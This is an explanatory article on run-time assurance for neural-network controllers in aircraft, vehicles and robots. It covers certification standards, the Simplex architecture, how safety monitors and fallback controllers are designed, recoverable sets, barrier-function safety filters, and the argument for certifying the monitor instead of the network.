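# Certifying the monitor instead of the neural network: fallback architectures for learned controllers

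## What is a certified monitor with a fallback controller, and why is it proposed for neural networks?

Run-time assurance keeps a machine safe by supervising it while it operates, instead of by proving beforehand that every component is correct. Engineers now propose it for machines steered by neural networks, especially aircraft but also cars, robots and industrial plant. The network stays uncertified, and designers surround it with conventional software that regulators know how to assess. A monitor checks the network's commands or the machine itself, a fallback controller can supply simpler commands, and a switch passes one of the two sets of commands to the actuators, the motors and hydraulics that move the machine.

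Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe an autopilot that works this way in *ASTM F3269*. The example comes from Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who had small private aircraft in mind. The autopilot uses machine learning and keeps learning in flight, so it flies better with use. Its commands reach the control surfaces only through the switch. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor directs the switch to the fallback controller. The pilot is a second fallback, and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. It is hard to see how anyone could certify such an autopilot by the ordinary route, if only because it keeps changing after it has been inspected.

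### What certification involves

Certification checks that a system meets the criteria for systems of its kind. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. A certification programme draws on evidence from both.

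*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from engineers in the aerospace, rail and car industries, describes a process for aircraft that starts with functions and moves to parts later. Engineers first define what the aircraft must do, then assess how bad the loss of each function would be, on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (Mobility Engineering, 2017) explains "catastrophic" as possible multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft. The severity largely determines the assurance level, which is the grade of rigour developers must apply, from E (lowest) to A (highest). Architecture also matters, because a redundant design can reduce the effect of a single failure.

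At the catastrophic end the target is one failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the arithmetic behind that figure. The goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each then gets a hundredth of the allowance:

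10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing on a single aircraft cannot show that a component meets the target. For software, regulators therefore scrutinize the development process. The assurance level determines how rigorous that process must be, on the reasoning that more rigorous development leaves fewer errors.

Much of that discipline consists of tracing. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must trace each system requirement that software will carry out to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, and then to source code. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, stresses that every piece of source code and every test case must also trace back to a requirement. For example, if an autopilot must never command a bank steeper than 30 degrees, an auditor can find the comparison with 30 in the code and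 the test case that tried 31 in the test records.

The method depends on a precise statement of what the software should do. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper by Goodloe, gives the textbook form: if a condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program ends in a state where a condition φ holds. Engineers can also use this specification to work out what counts as wrong behaviour. They then measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within a decision. If no requirement-based test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

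Unlike in aviation, no authority certifies a car's individual equipment, as Delseny and colleagues point out. A new model must meet national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics and software. It relies on the same two practices, tracing requirements and testing against them. For railways, an independent assessor must also report on how the design meets its safety requirements before it can be approved.

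### Why a trained network fits badly

One layer of a neural network computes σ(Wx + b) by multiplying its inputs x by a table of weights W, adding some constants b, and applying a simple fixed function σ to the result. The program that does this is short, and a team could trace every line of it to a requirement to multiply and add correctly. But much the same program would run a network that flies an aircraft or one that sorts photographs of birds. The two networks differ mostly in the numbers W and b, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted a set of examples. Goodloe writes that "the data is the algorithm", and Delseny and colleagues similarly say that data determine how a learned algorithm behaves, whereas instructions determine the behavior of a classical one.

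Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any direct link from a requirement to its implementation. Nobody can pick out one weight among thousands and name the requirement it serves. Tracing is also difficult at the requirements end, because the intended behaviour emerges from the training examples rather than from a written list of things the system "shall" do.

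Test coverage, which exposes untested branches in ordinary code, reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Engineers can test the network on examples held back from training, but the result is a statistical argument about inputs that resemble those examples. It doesn't establish how the network will behave in situations that the training data never contained. Moving a network from the powerful computers used for training to a small onboard computer can also introduce subtle differences.

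Researchers have built tools that mathematically prove properties of neural networks. Goodloe's survey found that these tools worked well on small examples but scaled poorly. It also identified a more basic problem, which is that engineers had few properties to prove, because it is hard to write a specification for something like a hummingbird.

A neural network may still be certifiable at the lower levels. The FAA has agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, a level D function. SAE published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* to explain how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, and the committee behind it has since been writing a new standard for machine learning, ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, from the European half of that committee, still lists the standard as a draft, with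 a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its first issue will cover only levels C and D, and the members have not agreed on guidance for A and B. A network that moves an airliner's control surfaces, with nothing to catch its mistakes, would belong near the top of the scale, where this guidance is missing.

Run-time assurance relies on the fact that it is often easy to specify some of the things an aircraft must never do, even though it may be hopeless to specify good flying in a form that someone could trace to a network's weights. Goodloe's example is a learned autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. A conventional program can check this throughout the flight without any knowledge of how the autopilot works. Such a program could not check whether an image classifier had correctly recognised a Persian cat, so the proposal suits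 controllers better than perception.

### The components and what passes between them

The fullest public description of the arrangement is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), written by the uncrewed aircraft committee of ASTM International, a standards organisation. ASTM calls a component "assured" when there is enough evidence that its development was acceptably rigorous, which is what "certified" means in looser usage. Four of the arrangement's five components must be assured.

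| ASTM's name | Plain name | Receives | Sends | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Neural network controller | Data from the aircraft, with no restriction on quality | Its command, to the switch; also to the input manager if the monitor checks commands | No |
| Input manager | Input checks | Trusted and untrusted data; the network's command where the monitor needs it | Checked data, to the monitor and the fallback controller | Yes |
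| Safety monitor | Monitor | Checked data only | One choice of controller, to the switch | Yes |
| Recovery function | Fallback controller | Checked data only | Its command, to the switch | Yes |
| RTA switch | Switch | The monitor's choice; the commands of both controllers | Exactly one command, to the aircraft | Yes |

The rest of the safety layer depends on the input manager, because even a well-written monitor gives no protection if it works from a corrupt altitude reading. The input manager first filters out values that cannot be right. For example, a magnetometer may deliver its heading as a 32-bit number, which can hold values far beyond 360, so the input manager must mark anything outside the range from 0 to 360 degrees as invalid. It then compares measurements with one another and with known models of how an aircraft behaves, and it can combine several poor sensors into one better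 estimate. It also reports the accuracy and delay of the data it sends.

ASTM lets designers choose whether the monitor watches the network's command, the command that leaves the switch, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or some mixture of these. A monitor of the whole aircraft need not receive the network's output. If it does, the switch receives the command directly, while the monitor receives a copy through the input manager. The working group was still debating this routing when Nagarajan and colleagues wrote their account of the draft. The concern was that untrusted data might corrupt the monitor, so the published edition sends the monitor's copy through the input manager's checks.

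The monitor acts when a measured quantity crosses the trigger threshold, which is set inside the true safety limit to leave time to recover. A designer may split the monitor into several, each for a different hazard, but then an arbitrator must reduce their recommendations to a single choice. Only the monitor controls the switch. The fallback controller must have a command ready when it is selected, and ASTM also recommends that it alert the monitor when it cannot produce one.

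This layout also applies to components other than neural networks. In ASTM's first worked example, a ground-collision avoidance system, the uncertified component is the human pilot, who holds a licence but can still become disoriented or black out. The complex function can also be a commercial component whose source code the aircraft builder has never seen.

### Where the idea came from, and its many names

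The arrangement predates the current interest in learned controllers. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, a way to upgrade a control system's software safely while the system was running. It lets an engineer try a promising new controller on live equipment with a trusted one as backup. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aerospace under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity", with a high-assurance controller backing up a high-performance one. Sha also saw a use for it in semiconductor manufacturing, mainly to improve performance rather than safety.

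Aiello and colleagues used the name "run-time assurance" in the title of a 2010 paper on flight-critical control systems, and in 2013 Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied it to this framework in a study of the state of the art. In 2015 Schierman and colleagues developed the scheme for adaptive flight controllers, which adjust themselves in the air, and allowed for several fallback controllers instead of one. ASTM published the first edition of its standard in 2017. By then, learned controllers had been flying with this kind of fallback for years. Kannan, who co-wrote the history, has flown an experimental aircraft over two decades with a neural network that learns how the aircraft's actual dynamics differ from the designers' model, and with a human safety pilot as the fallback. When Hobbs and colleagues described Simplex in 2021, they listed a neural network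 as an ordinary candidate for the high-performance role.

They also say that people in many fields have reinvented the technique, so it has many names. The whole scheme is called Simplex, run-time assurance, sandboxing, active safety or, in work on reinforcement learning, shielding. The neural network serves as the "primary", "advanced", "nominal" or "complex" controller, and the fallback is the "backup", "recovery", "reversionary" or "safety" controller. Two other terms can mislead. "Baseline controller" means the fallback in some papers and the primary controller in others. "Safety filter" can mean the whole technique, or only the variant that changes an unsafe command as little as necessary instead of switching to another controller.

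### Bounding a network is not certifying it

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, warn that readers easily mistake run-time assurance for a way of certifying complex flight controllers. The certified components keep the aircraft within stated limits whatever the network commands. This guarantee covers the aircraft's behaviour rather than the network's, so the network itself remains uncertified.

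The notation of Hobbs and colleagues makes the difference visible. They treat the safety layer as a function that takes the state of the machine, x, and the command the network wants, u_des, and returns the command that the actuators receive:

u_act = f(x, u_des).

In the safety analysis of f, the network is only the source of u_des. The analysis does not depend on the network's weights, training data or size, so it does not get harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat it when they install a new version. ASTM counts this among the practical benefits and wants developers to be able to upgrade the uncertified part after certification with as little rework as possible. Another benefit is that developers can use mature automotive components that have long service records but lack the paperwork aviation requires.

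Nagarajan and colleagues hold that the safety layer must meet the assurance level that the network's function would have required. If that function is level A, the monitor, the switch, the input checks and the fallback controller must all be level A. The fallback may fly less well than the network, but it has to be safe everywhere the network operates. NASA guidance similarly requires that a run-time assurance scheme be trusted before it is deployed. Any saving comes from the certified parts being simpler than the network and of a kind that existing methods can handle.

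A bound also doesn't show whether the network performs well. A network that reached its limits every few minutes would be safe but nearly useless, because the fallback would do most of the flying. ASTM tells designers not to use the scheme to make up for a poor complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise expect some independent confidence in the primary controller. They would not use the scheme where a simple controller can do the job, because a monitor and a switch add cost, more parts that can fail and more places for an attacker to get in. Designers also don't have to treat the network as a complete black box. Hook and colleagues, studying autopilots for small aircraft in 2016, argued that a developer who has done part of the conventional assurance work on the uncertified component should get partial credit for it.

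## How does the monitor decide when to intervene, and what does it do?

For example, suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A neural network controls its speed and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The fallback controller can only brake at 6 m/s² until the vehicle stops. To prevent a collision, the monitor needs the distance to the wall, d, and the vehicle's speed, v. Together, these values are called the state of the system.

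### The last moment at which braking still works

The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit at present. Here that means any state in which the vehicle has not touched the wall, which makes it a poor guide to danger. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, and no brakes could save it. (They call this larger set the "constraint set" and keep "safe set" for the states that a controller can still save, so readers who go to the literature should check which meaning an author has in mind.)

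The recoverable set is smaller. It contains only the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. A vehicle that brakes at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its state is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 20 m/s this comes to 33.3 m. This distance depends on the fallback as much as on the vehicle. A gentler fallback that braked at 4 m/s² would need 50 m, so the set would exclude every state between 33.3 m and 50 m, even though harder braking could still prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest set that any controller could achieve the viability kernel. A simple or gentle fallback usually covers only part of it.

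*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) adds to the definition the condition that, from any recoverable state, the fallback must keep the system in recoverable states forever. Full braking meets this condition because the vehicle's stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance available.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, describe the boundary of this set as the point where control passes to the fallback. A real vehicle would hit the wall if its monitor waited that long, because the brakes don't bite at the instant of the check. Suppose that up to 0.2 s can pass between a check and braking, including the wait for the next check. In the worst case the network accelerates fully throughout:

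- distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 4.04 m
- speed at the end of the delay: 20 + 2 × 0.2 = 20.4 m/s
- distance needed to stop from there: 20.4² ÷ (2 × 6) = 34.7 m

The monitor must therefore act by the time the distance falls to 38.7 m. This trigger threshold rises with speed. If the distance sensor can read 1 m too long, the threshold becomes 39.7 m. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, even a small speed error matters: a vehicle doing 20.5 m/s when its sensor reads 20 needs another 1.8 m. Delay has a larger effect. If 0.5 s passes between the check and braking, the vehicle covers 10.25 m, reaches 21 m/s and then needs 36.75 m to stop, which puts the threshold at 47.0 m.

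The switching rule generalises this sum. The monitor accepts the network's command only if the system will still be in the recoverable set when the fallback could next take over, whatever the network does in the meantime. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. If the system starts in a recoverable state, each accepted command leaves it in another recoverable state, and each rejected command hands control to the fallback in a state it can handle. The same argument applies at the next check, and it doesn't depend on how the network chose its command.

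Designers can approximate the rule instead of calculating it in full. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common shortcut that shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the timestep and the fastest rate at which the state can change. While the network accelerates the vehicle from 20 to 20.4 m/s, the spare distance, d − v²/(2b), can shrink by at most 27.2 m each second. Over a 0.2 s timestep, this gives a margin of 5.4 m and a threshold of 38.8 m, which is a few centimetres more cautious than the full calculation.

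A monitor that has access to the network's command can intervene later. If the network is already braking at 3 m/s² and the switch holds that command for the full 0.2 s, the vehicle covers 3.94 m, slows to 19.4 m/s and needs another 31.4 m to stop. The monitor can then leave the network in control down to 35.3 m. Hobbs and colleagues call this a probe step. The monitor calculates the next state under the network's command and accepts the command if that state is recoverable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same one-step prediction for a parcel robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement 2 m wide. A controller trained by reinforcement learning steers the robot, and a conventional path-following algorithm is the fallback.

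Checks take time too, and the machine keeps moving while they run. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) works out how far ahead a monitor must look if it observes the system at fixed intervals and needs up to one interval to finish a check. Each check must cover the warning time the fallback needs plus two intervals, since one passes while the check runs and another before the next verdict arrives. The vehicle takes 3.4 s to stop from 20.4 m/s, so a monitor that observed it every 0.1 s would have to look 3.6 s ahead.

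### When crossing the threshold is not enough

A larger safety margin makes false takeovers more likely, so designers also have to work out how late the monitor can intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study of this question for the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which overrides a pilot instead of a network. Pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system starts a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, the takeover doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

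A predicted violation is not always a sufficient reason to act. The same system must not start a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling, at very low airspeed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Although the system is meant to avoid collisions, its designers ranked preventing them third, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

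A system can also approach several limits at once. One architecture that Hobbs and colleagues describe has a separate monitor and recovery for each hazard and deals with the most critical hazard first, as a human pilot would. An aircraft close to both the ground and a no-fly zone would climb away from the ground, even if it had to fly through the zone. A system that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance can instead select a manoeuvre that avoids both, but the integration adds a great deal of cost and development time.

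### Computing the recoverable set for harder systems

A school formula gives the vehicle's recoverable set because the vehicle has two state variables and moves in a straight line. An F-16 model can have 16 state variables, coupled by nonlinear equations. For systems like that, engineers look for a set they can prove is recoverable, and accept that it will be smaller than the full recoverable set.

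One classical tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that behaves like energy and that the fallback controller always reduces. If V falls along every path, a system that starts with V ≤ c can never reach a state with V > c. The designer picks the largest c for which the whole region V ≤ c lies inside the safety limits, and that region is a recoverable set. For a linear system under fallback control, ẋ = Ax, the designer chooses a positive definite matrix Q and solves

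AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. Then V(x) = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function, and the region is an ellipsoid.

Hobbs and colleagues work through a small example, a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Under their fallback, V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² decreases everywhere except at rest, at the rate 0.2x₁² + 2x₂². The ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the square of permitted states and covers about 69% of it. The monitor only has to compute V and compare it with 1, but it also rejects some states in the corners from which the fallback would have recovered.

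When the dynamics and the limits are both linear, standard optimisation software can find the fallback controller and its ellipsoid together by solving a linear matrix inequality. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) bases its switching logic on such an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1. Nonlinear systems have no equally direct method. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a related proof, called a barrier certificate, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. It shows that no path under the fallback crosses a certain boundary, but need not show that the system settles down. Staying safe forever may still be too weak a requirement if the machine drifts for minutes before returning to its course. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*,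 criticise existing fallback designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory.

Real recoverable sets often aren't symmetrical and convex like ellipsoids, so reachability analysis can follow their shape more closely. It starts from a region of states and calculates every state the system could reach from there under the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, apply it to a later version of the parcel robot, whose state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. They first find a small ellipsoid in which the fallback is stable on any bend. Then they take the full range of states and calculate where the robot could go in the next 3.5 seconds. If all the calculated paths stay within 1 m and end inside the ellipsoid, the region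 is recoverable. If not, the software splits it into smaller cells and repeats the check, up to a fixed depth.

This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for a single fallback configuration, but it is done before the robot is in use, and during operation the monitor only looks up the result. Jäger and colleagues measured an average of 0.028 ms per decision and a maximum of 4.13 ms, within a control period of 50 ms. They also calculate a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. The monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the sets that apply, so it can be less conservative on a gentle bend than on a tight one.

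A second fallback can enlarge the set further. The slower of the robot's two fallback configurations can recover from larger deviations, while the faster one returns to the path sooner. The monitor accepts a command if either configuration could recover from the result, and it may switch from the slow one to the fast one during a recovery. Jäger and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs per set-up, reversing the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each run. The robot was on average 0.44 m off the path when the fallback took over with both configurations available, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one. No run exceeded the 1 m limit. However, the simulator used the same equations as the proof, and predicting one step ahead was not enough on the physical robot.

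Reachability analysis also suffers from the wrapping effect. Software stores a region of states as a simple shape, such as a box or a polytope. The true region bends as the system moves, so the software must enclose it in a new shape at each step, and the extra space in these shapes accumulates. The calculated region can then overlap unsafe states that the real system would never reach. The analysis therefore leaves some recoverable states out of the recoverable set, and the monitor makes false takeovers.

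*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enlarge the set of known recoverable states during operation. When a command would take the system out of this set, the fallback takes over. The software then tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from the state that the command would have produced. If the proof succeeds, that state and those reachable from it join the set, and the monitor won't intervene there again. If it fails, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known set. Because the network tends to revisit the same states, fewer new proofs are needed over time. The proofs keep each enlargement sound, but the monitor gradually comes to differ from the one that an authority inspected.

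The remaining option is to test one state at a time while the machine runs, without a map of recoverable states. The monitor predicts the next state under the network's command, then simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a backup set, a small set of states already known to be permanently safe. For the vehicle, the backup set consists of states in which it is stopped short of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its backup set may be a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

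Hobbs and colleagues call these methods implicit because the monitor never has a formula for the recoverable set, whereas explicit methods calculate the set in advance. Implicit methods handle complicated systems and changing surroundings better, since a new obstacle only changes the input to the simulation. However, they need more computing power on board, and long predictions are more sensitive to noise. A larger backup set shortens the prediction, so designers can reduce computation during operation by doing more in advance. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combines the two approaches and reports that this let the complex controller run more often on an inverted pendulum while maintaining safety.

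Other moving objects make prediction harder. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor calculates the regions that its own vehicle and an opponent could reach, and switches to a collision-avoiding controller if the two regions overlap or if its own region touches an obstacle. It assumes that the opponent will hold its speed and direction over the short prediction period. A guarantee based on this assumption no longer holds if the opponent brakes.

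### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans instead of proving the fallback

All these methods need a fallback whose behaviour engineers can analyse, or at least simulate in time to intervene. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the fallback be proved safe in advance, so the fallback can be a second neural network that sometimes makes mistakes.

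What keeps the machine safe is a stored plan. At every step the monitor holds a sequence of commands that it has already found to be permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command for ever. One control cycle runs as follows:

1. The network produces a command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan that starts with this command and continues with its own attempt at an escape.
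3. The monitor simulates the candidate. If the system is uncertain, it calculates all the reachable states instead.
4. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it isn't, or if the check runs out of time, the old plan stays.
5. The switch sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and removes it from the plan.

For the vehicle, a candidate plan might be one step of the network's chosen acceleration, followed by full braking until the vehicle stops. As long as this leaves enough room to stop, the candidate passes and the network stays in control. The first candidate that would hit the wall fails, and the vehicle carries out the rest of the previous plan, which is to brake immediately.

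The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and only another permanently safe plan can replace it, so it always has one. This holds for any output of the network or the fallback, provided that the monitor never accepts an unsafe plan and its model of the machine is accurate. A second theorem, about performance, shows that the network keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor recognises every safe plan. A bad fallback therefore reduces performance without making the system unsafe.

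Mehmood and colleagues first tested the scheme on simulated robots that start around a circle and must cross to the opposite side. They weakened the planning software by cutting short its calculations. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the previous plan took the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the monitor fell back on the stored plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7. Calculating the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds or less when they added sensor noise or disturbances to the seven-robot case.

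The other case study puts groups of F-16s on converging courses. The fallback is a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. That system was analysed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, so using it with more aircraft is a fair test of an unreliable fallback. The monitor's safety limit is 1,500 feet (about 460 m).

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the collision-avoidance networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
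|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the row for four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the monitored version performed better. It let the aircraft fly almost straight to their destinations, while the networks alone pushed them more than a mile apart. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

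Computing time is the weak point. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, with a new decision every two seconds. In two seconds, a single processor simulating all fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight, which is short for a manoeuvre that must end with every aircraft flying level and moving apart. Faster code or several processors would help. If the check is still too slow, the aircraft continue on their stored plans and stay safe, but make less progress.

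The layout in ASTM's standard requires an assured fallback controller. Black-Box Simplex shifts the certifier's work to the monitor, which must be assured to simulate the whole machine correctly and on time. Such a monitor is a larger program than one that compares a formula's value with a threshold.

### Safety filters: correcting the command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt because the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² until the threshold and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard on the passengers and the brakes. Gradually shifting weight from the network to the fallback as danger approaches would smooth the transition, but a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average command steers straight at it. Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting commands can cancel out in this way, which makes blended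 control hard to certify.

A safety filter keeps the network's command and changes it as little as necessary. For the vehicle, the filter works with the spare distance

h = d − v²/(2b),

which is positive when there is room to stop and zero at the last possible moment. The filter limits how fast h may shrink. Far from the wall it can shrink quickly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. In symbols, with ḣ for the rate of change of h and α for a constant that the designer chooses,

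ḣ + αh ≥ 0.

The distance d falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the acceleration. So ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives a ceiling on the acceleration:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, a vehicle at 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall has h = 26.7 m, and the ceiling is 2 m/s². The network cannot command more than that, so the filter changes nothing. At 50 m, h is 16.7 m and the ceiling is −1 m/s², so the vehicle must already brake, but gently. The table gives the ceiling for other distances and values of α, always at 20 m/s and with no brake delay.

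| Distance to wall | α = 0.5 per second | α = 1 per second | α = 3 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | no effect |
| 50 m | −3.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² | no effect |
| 40 m | −5.0 m/s² | −4.0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 35 m | −5.75 m/s² | −5.5 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gradually, while a large one makes it act almost like a switch. The ceiling never drops below −6 m/s² as long as h is not negative, so the filter never requires more braking than the vehicle can deliver. This essential property comes from the v²/(2b) term in the formula. If the designer had used the distance alone, h = d, the rate of change of h would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

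A function like h is a control barrier function, and Hobbs and colleagues call the general method active set invariance filtering. It applies to systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the command u may contain several numbers, such as steering and braking. At each step the filter solves a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the commands that the actuators can carry out,

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

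The first line selects the command closest to the network's own, u_des. The second repeats the condition on h, but writes out the rate of change of h and lets α be any increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the network's command already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

Filters can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit filter uses a formula for h derived in advance, as above, and can work without a fallback controller, though Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one in case the program has no solution. An implicit filter simulates the fallback from the current state and requires every sampled point on that path to stay within the limits and the last point to be in the backup set. To turn this into conditions on the present command, it must also calculate how a small change now would shift each later point. The designer then doesn't have to search for a large h, but the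 filter takes more computing and needs a fallback whose commands vary smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of filter and both kinds of switch on an object under constant thrust towards an obstacle. All four confined the object to similar regions, but the filters were slightly more cautious because of the α term.

The hard part is finding a valid barrier function h, which Jäger and colleagues describe as an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited actuators. They add that the optimisation becomes much harder for systems outside the form above and may not finish on time, and that conflicting constraints can leave it without a solution.

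Hobbs and colleagues also write that filters eliminate chatter, the rapid switching of commands near a boundary. Jäger and colleagues disagree and list it among the main faults of filters, because small fluctuations in the state can turn the constraint on and off. In the vehicle example, much seems to depend on α. At 20 m/s, an error of 1 m in the measured distance moves the ceiling by 0.3α m/s². Nobody would notice the change with α = 1, but with α = 10 it is 3 m/s², and a noisy sensor would make the braking jerky.

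### Handing control back

After a switch intervenes, the monitor must decide when the network may resume control. In an unlatched design, the network resumes as soon as the trigger condition clears. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition.

Without a latch, the vehicle would lurch towards the wall, alternately braking and accelerating. While the fallback brakes, the trigger threshold falls slightly faster than the distance to the wall, so the vehicle gains 1.6 m of margin each second. When the network accelerates again at a speed of around 20 m/s, the margin shrinks by 27 m per second. A second of braking therefore allows only about 0.06 seconds of acceleration before the monitor has to intervene again. Such rapid switching can wear out the actuators, and in other systems it can make the machine unstable even if each controller is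 stable on its own.

A minimum dwell time is the simplest remedy. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 design returns control to the network only if the predicted next state is recoverable and a fixed time has passed since the fallback took over, long enough for the system to settle. A fixed time has to allow for the slowest recovery, so it often delays the return unnecessarily. Their 2026 version replaces it with a condition on the state. The network resumes once the robot is inside the small ellipsoid where the fallback is stable and the Lyapunov function has dropped to a set fraction of its value at the edge. This creates hysteresis, because the condition for returning control is stricter than the one for taking it away, so a slight wobble can't trigger both in turn. In their simulations, fractions between 0.8 and 1.0 made no systematic difference, which they attribute to the ellipsoid lying well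 inside the recoverable set.

Black-Box Simplex has no waiting period, so the network regains control at the first step where the monitor accepts a plan that begins with the network's command. Control may then alternate often, but each change relies on a complete new escape plan. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) considers a learned controller that has to reach a goal, and proves that under its conditions the supervisor switches only finitely often and the system reaches the goal in finite time.

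A release condition can also be too strict. If the vehicle's designers required 10 m of margin above the trigger threshold before the network could resume, the fallback would stay in control indefinitely, because braking from 38.7 m stops the vehicle at most about 5 m from the wall. The robot avoids this problem because its fallback steers it back to the middle of the path, far from any limit. A fallback that only stops the vehicle near the danger needs another way to end the intervention, such as a human operator who assesses the situation and returns control by hand.

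## Why would certifying only the monitor be enough?

Supporters of run-time assurance base their argument for certification on the switching rule, which works regardless of how the network chose its command. If the machine's safety follows from facts about the safety layer alone, an authority can check those facts, and the safety case doesn't need to cover how the network works internally.

### The argument in premises

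The argument has four premises:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Every command that reaches the actuators passes through the safety layer.
3. The safety layer lets a network command through only if the system will still be in a recoverable state when the fallback controller could next take over. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once.
4. From any recoverable state, the fallback controller keeps the system within its safety limits and in recoverable states.

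Conclusion: the system stays within its safety limits, whatever commands the network sends.

The conclusion follows from the premises, none of which depends on any property of the network. It would still follow if a random number generator replaced the network, although the machine would do very little useful work.

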